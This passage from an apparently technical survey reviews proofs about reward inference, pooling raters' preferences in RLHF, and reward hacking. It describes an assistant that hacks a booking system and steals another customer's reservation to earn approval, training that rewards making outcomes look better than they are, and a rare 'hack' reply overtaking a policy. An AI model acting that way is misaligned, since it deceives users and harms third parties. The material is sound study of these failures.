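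The proof relies on potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose a traveller can go straight to the beach or stop in a town on the way. One traveller gets a reward of 1 for going straight and 0 for each leg of the detour. A second also gets 1 for going straight, but gets 180 for reaching the town and −200 for the leg from there to the beach. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0 to the second traveller, so both behave identically. At 0.89 it is worth 2, which makes it better than going straight. An observer who assumes 0.89 has to infer the same reward for both travellers. Judged at 0.89, that reward will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

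The same thing happens when the observer misunderstands how the world works. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go right, up and right, or down and right. One person might get a reward of 1 for each of those three moves. Another might get −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for trying to move right, and if their rewards for moving left are the exact opposites, they behave identically everywhere. An observer who believes the grid isn't slippery can't tell from their behaviour which reward either person has. If the grid really weren't slippery, the first person would want to go right and the second left.

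The two examples suggest how much the theorems matter in practice. The grid example works with small rewards but involves a large error about the floor, while the traveller example works with a small error about patience but uses rewards of 180 and −200 for a difference of 1 in the outcome. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can break the guarantee, and that restricting the possible rewards might restore it. The designer would then have to be sure that the true reward was among those still allowed.

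They also prove that no continuous model (one in which a slight change in reward changes behaviour only slightly) can guarantee good inference after a small change in the observed behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 whose two options differ in reward by 0.01 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would pick the same option 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two preferences. Excluding small rewards does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large while leaving the preference just as faint. However, the distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it treats the reversal of a faint preference as a complete failure, even though the person in this example would lose only 0.01 per choice.

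### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a different approach. It measures the error in the human model as the KL divergence between how the person chooses and how the method assumes they choose, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

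Their worst case is as bad as those of Skalse and Abate. They prove that for any environment with continuous actions (such as the angle of a steering wheel), any finite set of demonstrations, and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible parameters allows.

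The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. If the record contains an angle of 12.3 degrees, this person has a sharp peak of probability at 12.3 and almost none at 12.2 or 12.4. The peak is so narrow that it hardly affects the KL divergence, but it determines how well each reward explains the record. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, since real drivers who often choose 12.3 degrees also choose angles close to it.

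They exclude such cases by assuming that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that, for any observed action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as the parameters change, by at least a fixed amount $c$. Roughly, if raising a reward has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

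$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. The average on the right covers the states the person actually visits. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

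Suppose someone is indifferent between two options and picks each half the time, but the method assumes that people favour whichever comes first, choosing it 57% of the time when the options are equally good. The KL divergence between the actual and assumed choice probabilities is about 0.01. Given an even split, the method infers that the first option is worse by 0.28, which offsets the supposed bias. If the true difference must lie between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.08 and the bound allows an error of just under 0.5, which is loose but rules out very large errors.

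Hong and colleagues tested the result in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. With several simulated biases, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. These experiments show that the worst case is not typical, at least in simple tasks where the researchers knew the true reward.

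Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward by squared distance. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a large squared distance, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. The positive result therefore supports work on better models of people, but anyone relying on the bound has to check that log-concavity holds for the bias in question.

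### Options the person never had

A method can also assume the wrong set of options. Suppose a diner prefers steak to soup, but the kitchen has run out of steak, so the diner orders soup ten nights in a row. An observer who thinks steak was available will conclude that the diner prefers soup, even though the diner made no mistake and the observer has the right rule for how people choose.

An observer may do no harm by leaving out an option the diner had. If the menu offers steak, soup and salad, a Boltzmann-rational diner with β = 1 orders steak about 7.4 times as often as soup, whatever the salad is worth. An observer who doesn't know about the salad, and discards the nights when the diner ordered it, still correctly infers the difference in value between steak and soup.

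Freedman, Shah and Dragan classify errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and find that some neither help nor harm on average. Skalse and Abate cite the same paper for cases where the effect is catastrophic. The danger is greatest for demonstrations, because a person teaching a robot may not have thought of the better path or may have been unable to move the robot's arm along it.

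### Judging a path by its reward or by its regret

When people compare trajectory fragments, both options are visible, but the method still needs an assumption about how people judge them. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards along each fragment. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from judging a fragment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible from its starting state.

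Suppose that every step in a maze earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the exit. In one clip, a walker who starts ten steps from the exit takes three steps towards it. In another, a walker who starts three steps from the exit takes three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a rater who adds up rewards would pick each one half the time. The first walker has a regret of 0. The second ends six steps from the exit, so it needs at least nine steps in total instead of three, which is a regret of 6. With β = 1, a rater who judges by regret picks the first clip 99.8% of the time.

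If raters judge by regret but the method assumes they add up rewards, the method can still fit their choices perfectly by learning a reward of 0 for every step along the shortest route and a penalty for every other step. This does no harm in the original maze, because the learned reward is the true one with potential shaping, where the potential is each position's negative distance from the exit. But suppose walking east from some position used to mean bumping into a wall, which wasted a step and earned a penalty of 1, and someone replaces that wall with a door that leads straight out. A method that attached the penalty to walking east from that position will still penalize that step by 1 and the old route by nothing, so the system will keep walking the long way round.

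Raters who judge by regret must know how good the best continuation would have been, which is easy in a small maze and difficult in an unfamiliar task. A rater who is wrong about the shortest route will penalise good steps.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often cannot see everything the system did. The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a confirmed reservation and gives a thumbs up, though they would have objected if they had known how the assistant got it.

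Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF in this situation. If raters judge by what they believe happened, and the method assumes they saw everything, training rewards the system for what raters believe. For any policy, one can write

$$\text{believed reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate},$$

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters think outcomes better or worse than they are. A system can therefore raise its score without doing better work. It can increase the overestimate by making outcomes look better than they are, or it can reduce the underestimate by paying to display good work.

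The restaurant is an example of the first. Suppose an honest booking is worth 5 to the user, an honest report that the restaurant is full is worth 0, and a stolen booking is worth −10. If the user assumes every confirmation is honest, a stolen booking scores 5. Training will then favour theft over an honest report, even though theft is 10 worse for the user.

The second can happen even when the system is completely honest. Suppose an assistant repairs a program, which is worth 5 to the user, and says so in one line. The user can't check the repair and thinks there is a 60% chance that it worked, so this response scores 3. The assistant could instead add a long demonstration that convinces the user but wastes time worth 1. That response scores 4, so training favours it, although the user ends up with 4 instead of 5. Some demonstrations are worth the time because they let people catch errors,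 but this one doesn't benefit the user because the repair was already sound.

Both effects arise even when raters are perfectly rational and have reasonable beliefs, so teaching raters to avoid biases would not remove them. Giving raters more information would remove them, if raters had time to examine it. Dragan argues that systems should stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on a single learned reward. This would help when a reward model has learned to reward an accidental feature, such as emojis, but she adds that it would not help with systematically biased feedback. A user who approves of every confirmed reservation gives consistent evidence for the wrong reward, so the system's uncertainty will shrink as the approvals accumulate.

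### Learning how people go wrong

According to Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a method that correctly models a person's irrationality can infer their reward better than it could from an optimal expert. Alice's walk suggests why. An optimal walker who goes to the café reveals only that the café is better. Alice's route, as Evans and colleagues point out, implies that the café is better but not by too much, since otherwise she would have resisted the doughnuts. The advantage disappears if the method assumes the wrong bias.

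One could also try to learn the bias from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. We would expect this difficulty if behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's reward from the planner that acts on it.

Some mistakes disappear with practice, and an observer can use this to infer what a person prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. It proves what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how such a person learns.

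Under the weaker assumption, the learner's average regret per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by predicting, at each step, that the learner's most recent action is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is a single state, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the reward. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only the best action may be of little use in practice, particularly if the learned reward has to work in a new environment.

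Under the stronger assumption, the learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on an estimate of the reward that becomes accurate over time. The observer can count how often the learner has chosen each action and convert the frequencies into rewards with the Boltzmann formula. Early experiments distort the result less as more choices accumulate. Suppose a viewer spends 20 evenings trying four genres equally, then watches thrillers 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. With β = 1, the true difference in reward between thrillers and any other genre is 2.8. The counts give an estimate of 2.2 after 100 further evenings and 2.7 after 1,000. The proof covers learners whose mistakes shrink as they learn. Alice's temptation would not shrink unless she learned to plan around it, so the method would keep treating the doughnuts she eats as evidence of what she wants.

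A good model of people's mistakes is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated video service. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks that keep people watching, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

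$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from the tricks the user is most susceptible to. The user's benefit is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$, relative to doing something else, so the tricks contribute nothing to it.

In simulations averaged over 150 users, a recommender that knew everything about the user and maximised viewing got users to finish about 77% of its videos, with an average benefit to them of about −2.4. One that always picked the video the user would most enjoy got users to finish only 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. Among the recommenders that maximised viewing, the one that initially knew only the user's preferences did the least harm, but its choices became worse for the user as it learned which tricks worked. The one that initially knew only the tricks did the most harm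 at first and improved as it learned what the user liked.

The simulation cannot show that real recommenders leave people worse off, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formula that calculates the user's benefit. A benefit of −2.4 corresponds to an average $\Delta_R^2$ of 0.124 and a benefit of +3 to 0.07. A formula that gave slightly higher values would have made both benefits positive, so the order of the results is more informative than their signs. The harm also requires a recommender that maximises something other than the user's benefit. Gorman and Armstrong reply that a system still under development does this, since it has not yet learned what people want.

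They conclude that systems should learn people's values directly, instead of first learning their biases and then deducing their values from behaviour. This advice conflicts with Evans and colleagues' approach, which learns values and biases together. It is also hard to apply fully, because answers to direct questions are behaviour too, and interpreting them requires some assumption about how people answer.

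## Proofs about pooling the choices of many people

Companies usually train a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters, without labels showing who made each choice. The model has to give each reply a single score even when raters disagree, so training determines how much each rater's preference counts, whether or not anyone has considered the weighting.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. The paper tests reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred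 the harmful answer 4% of the time, while one trained on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons did so 25% of the time. The harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness data does not solve the problem.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their average win rate, the share of raters who prefer a reply to another, averaged over all the other replies. This ranking is the same as the one produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of replies is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any reply any score.

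The loss is lowest when each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a \succ c),$$

where $p(a \succ c)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $c$. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

Suppose 51% of raters rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. Bradley–Terry training would give the scores below, with A's score set to 0.

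| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A majority of raters prefers A to B, yet B gets the top score. The model predicts that 67% of raters will choose B over A, but only 49% do. B leads only because the comparisons included C. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.04 higher than B. The winner can therefore depend on which other replies are in the dataset. B is still a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49% of raters rank A last.

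### Cycles

Even when every rater is consistent, there may be no set of scores that matches the group's majority preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts an even split on each pair.

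It is unclear how common cycles are in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't hold for every population, since raters who agree never produce a cycle. The result presumably also needs many replies, because with only three replies and rankings drawn at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%. The same paper cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues (2025), that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater judges each pair. But the "majority" on a pair is then one person's opinion, and the data can't show whether raters as a whole were closely split, such as 51–49.

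Nash learning from human feedback compares replies directly instead of scoring them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to produce the reply that raters prefer. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if it can choose replies at random. In practice, the method also penalizes each player for moving away from the starting policy, as RLHF does. To compare methods on equal terms, Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence from that policy.

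Without that limit, Nash learning gives each reply in the cycle above a third of the time. In the 51–49 example it always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. The other 49% of raters then get their least favourite reply every time.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

Social choice theorists study collective decisions and judge voting rules by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the learned reward scores the preferred reply higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to learn a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

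Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, training with any loss from a broad convex family, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both axioms. A simplified version of their construction has four replies with two features each. Raters compare all pairs equally often. The features have weights 1 and 3 for 60% of raters, and −1 and 0 for the other 40%.

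| Reply | Features | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every rater prefers d to c, but the learned reward scores c higher. The two replies are so similar that any moderate weights give them nearly the same score, so the loss barely depends on which one scores higher. The other comparisons therefore determine the weights, and those comparisons favour the first feature, which d has slightly less of than c.

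The proof relies on near-duplicates like these, so it does not show that training would override a strong unanimous preference. It also assumes fixed features, but engineers usually train the whole reward model, including the layers that produce the features. If the reward can take any value, average win rates always agree with a unanimous preference, though they can still contradict the majority, as in the 51–49 example.

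Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each reply a point for every other reply that a majority ranks below it, then builds the ranking from the top down, filling each place with the highest-scoring reply that the features allow. The rule never reverses a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training, on both synthetic and real data.

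### Falling short of average welfare

Votes show which option each person prefers, but not how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 20, the average effect is a gain of 3.2. If the 20% gain only 2, the average is a loss of 0.4. Raters who make no mistakes vote 80–20 against the information in both cases, so no method could use their comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

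Boltzmann-rational raters reveal more, because they choose more consistently when they care more. But someone who already picks an option 99% of the time can't show a much stronger preference. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion: the average welfare of the best available policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. Each reply is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

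$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many replies, even with unlimited raters. This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

To see why, suppose that β = 5 and that one reply is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other reply is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but when the first reply is compared with any other, the minority choose the first 99% of the time and the majority choose the other 62% of the time. When everyone's choices are pooled, every comparison between two replies comes out at about 50–50. The first reply is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the data identifies it as the better one.

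Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β.

For example, suppose β = 10 and there are three replies, a, b and c. One person in 2,000 values b at 1 and a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.05% of the time against 0.04%) because of the few people who value b. So b gets a higher score than a, although about 73% of people prefer a when they compare the two directly. If the starting policy hardly ever gives c and the KL limit keeps it that way, RLHF shifts the policy almost entirely to b, even though the average person would get 200 times as much value from a.

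This result requires the compared replies to differ greatly from the replies the starting policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as they usually do when engineers collect comparisons of the starting policy's own replies.

### Preference collapse

An assistant can end up giving only one side's answer even when its reward model captures exactly how people are divided. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one of two replies, a policy that maximises reward alone gives that reply every time.

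The KL penalty prevents this only under special conditions. The best policy under the penalty reweights the starting policy's probabilities by exp(reward/λ), so it is guaranteed to match the raters' split only if λ = 1 and the starting policy favours neither reply.

Suppose 60% of raters want an assistant to suggest tea and 40% want coffee. If the starting policy suggests each drink half the time, training with λ = 1 leads to tea 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With λ = 0.1, the assistant suggests tea 98% of the time. But if the starting policy suggested coffee 99.9% of the time, training with λ = 1 would still leave coffee at over 99.8%, even though most raters prefer tea. The penalty can therefore preserve the starting policy's bias against a majority as well as a minority.

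Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting probabilities are common. They drew random pairs of replies from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and usually found one reply vastly more probable than the other. They suggest length may be responsible, since each added word lowers a reply's probability. Their result is weaker evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same view in many wordings, each improbable.

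Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied replies, so that the best policy gives each reply with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. In practice, they apply the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model, because the unrestricted bonus produced unnatural text. On their measure, this brought the two models' choices between pairs of replies 29% and 41% closer to the raters' predicted split.

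Giving each answer as often as raters prefer it makes sense for matters of taste, but not for questions of fact. If 27% of raters preferred the answer that named the wrong South African president, an assistant that followed this rule would give the wrong answer 27% of the time.

### Raters who misreport

Raters who know how a method combines their choices can sometimes get a better result by misreporting them. In the 51–49 example, the 51% want A but get B. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 74.5% to 49%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 51%. Their only lie is about B and C, since everyone actually prefers B to C. These raters only want an assistant that suits them, unlike attackers who corrupt labels to plant a flaw.

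Some methods estimate a separate reward for each rater and maximise the average. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can manipulate these methods too. In one example, one rater cares only about a first feature and another only about a second. Reply a has 0.5 of each feature, and reply b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, the method picks a, which is worth 0.5 to each. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other rater likes it, their stated preferences about that feature cancel out and the method picks b. The first rater then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can destroy almost all the welfare that the best policy would provide, however many honest raters there are.

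A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a related rule, random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows their preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a report matters only if its author is picked. But suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another reply is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, so average welfare is 0.01 instead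 of 0.99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid most of this loss by making an extra assumption. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, takes the median across raters, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A rater whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it, because the median doesn't move. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater provides more comparisons, and if the number of raters grows too, average welfare approaches the best possible. The extra assumption is that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others. This would fail for features such as length and detail, since a reply can't be both very short and very detailed.

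### Better voting rules or a different target

Many researchers respond to these results by looking for better ways to combine preferences. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs training losses that approximate voting rules other than the Borda count, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. One such rule is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. No rule has every desirable property, so developers would still have to decide which properties matter most.

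A better voting rule also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of voters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy does not reflect society's preferences. It also cautions that some proposed links between voting theory and alignment still rest on preprints. Some developers train separate reward models for different groups or users, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that this changes the electorate without solving the problems of combining votes within it.

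*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because they leave out much of what people value and why. On this view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A college adviser's duties plausibly include telling students about aid they may qualify for, no matter how many other students find the information tedious. Such a duty would settle the Pell Grant case without a vote. But people also disagree about what an adviser, a doctor or a general-purpose assistant ought to do, and when negotiation fails, they still need a way to combine their views.

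## Proofs about optimising an imperfect learned reward

A learned reward can be nearly right and still lead to bad behaviour when a system maximises it, because strong optimisation favours whatever scores highest, including the few cases where the score is wrong. Several proofs establish when this happens and how bad it can get.

### A rare reply takes over

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to one question. A reply's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable. The learned reward puts 60% of its weight on true quality and 40% on a spurious feature that the raters' choices favoured but that doesn't help the user.

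| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward looks reliable. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88 across the starting policy's replies. It ranks the good reply above the mediocre one and misjudges only one reply, which the starting policy hardly ever gives.

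The next table gives the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting probabilities by exp(reward/λ), at several values of λ.

| λ | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
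| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because the good reply's learned reward is 0.14 higher than the mediocre reply's, while the hack's is only 0.02 higher than the good reply's. Once the mediocre reply has almost gone, further optimisation can only move probability from the good reply to the hack. Below a λ of about 0.008, the assistant is worse than it was before training. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so an engineer who watched only that would see steady progress.

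The values of λ mean little by themselves. If the hack scored 0.82 instead of 0.64, it would already make up 19% of replies at λ = 0.1. An engineer who stopped near λ = 0.03 would do well, but would need some measure of true quality to find that point.

The example depends on the reward model overrating a reply that the starting policy rarely gives. Rare replies are a likely place for such a mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

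### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a learned reward is safe to optimise however the optimisation proceeds. They call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

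where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the learned reward can never lower the true one.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the learned reward leaves out the kitchen, and the robot either cleans a room or does not, the learned reward and the owner's reward are unhackable, since the worst the robot can do is clean another room of equal worth instead of the kitchen. If the learned reward counts only the attic, the two are hackable, because the learned reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

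Even the safe reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time is worth 1 to the owner but 0 under the learned reward, so the worse policy gets the higher learned reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives them all the same value. Containing an open set means roughly that the set includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. The result holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies in different proportions, some small adjustment will raise one total and lower the other. The result also holds when only near-optimal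 policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because those sets contain open sets too.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general theorem about value inversions, which are pairs of policies that two value functions rank in opposite orders. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy set that contains an open set. Under these assumptions, any two non-constant value functions that rank the policies differently have an inversion. The value functions can differ in their rewards or in their models of how the world works, so a system with exactly the right reward can still rank the worse of two policies higher if its model of the world is slightly wrong.

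The theorem still applies under a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, because the policies within any such limit include an open set if the starting policy gives every action some probability. But the limit does reduce the possible damage. If true rewards for a reply lie between 0 and 1, a policy within a KL divergence of 0.02 of the starting policy has an expected true reward at most 0.1 lower.

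Reward hacking may be avoidable when training can end in only finitely many policies, as when engineers use a learned reward to choose among five saved versions of an assistant. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable learned reward that neither rates all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that they missed: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any two rewards that each prefer one policy to the other must rank them either the same way or in opposite ways. The corrected theorem guarantees that an unhackable reward exists, but reward learning might not find it.

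*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a repaired reward is unhackable when only two policies are compared, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. This roughly guarantees that training will not leave the system worse than the reference.

A single tiny disagreement between the learned and true rewards is enough to make the learned reward hackable, even if training would never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to do that. The theorem matters in practice when the optimiser can reach both policies in a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite order, and the difference in true reward is large. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are better treated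 as aids for training a policy in a controlled setting, and that developers should validate the policy before deploying it.

### Low average error and high regret

An error in the learned reward has a limited effect if it is small everywhere. If the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every state and action, then any policy's expected discounted total under the learned reward is within δ/(1 − γ) of its total under the true reward, where γ is the discount factor. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore has a regret of at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

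Engineers cannot check the error everywhere, so they usually measure its average on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A low average does not guarantee low regret. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible replies, the starting policy gives each equally often, and the best has a true reward of 0.9. The reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives a score of 1 to a harmful reply whose true reward is 0. The model's average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful reply, so its regret is 0.9.

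More data of the same kind might not reveal the mistake. A test on 1,000 random replies would miss the harmful one 37% of the time, and a real assistant has far more possible replies, each much rarer. Under a KL penalty, always giving the harmful reply incurs a penalty of 6.9λ. But always giving an equally rare excellent reply would incur the same penalty, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the harmful behaviour would also prevent the excellent one.

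This mismatch between error and regret is a worst case, because it requires the reward model to overrate a bad reply and the optimiser to find it. If the model underrated the reply instead, the system would avoid it. Sampling unusual replies, or collecting new judgements on the replies that training comes to favour, would make an overrated reply easier to catch.

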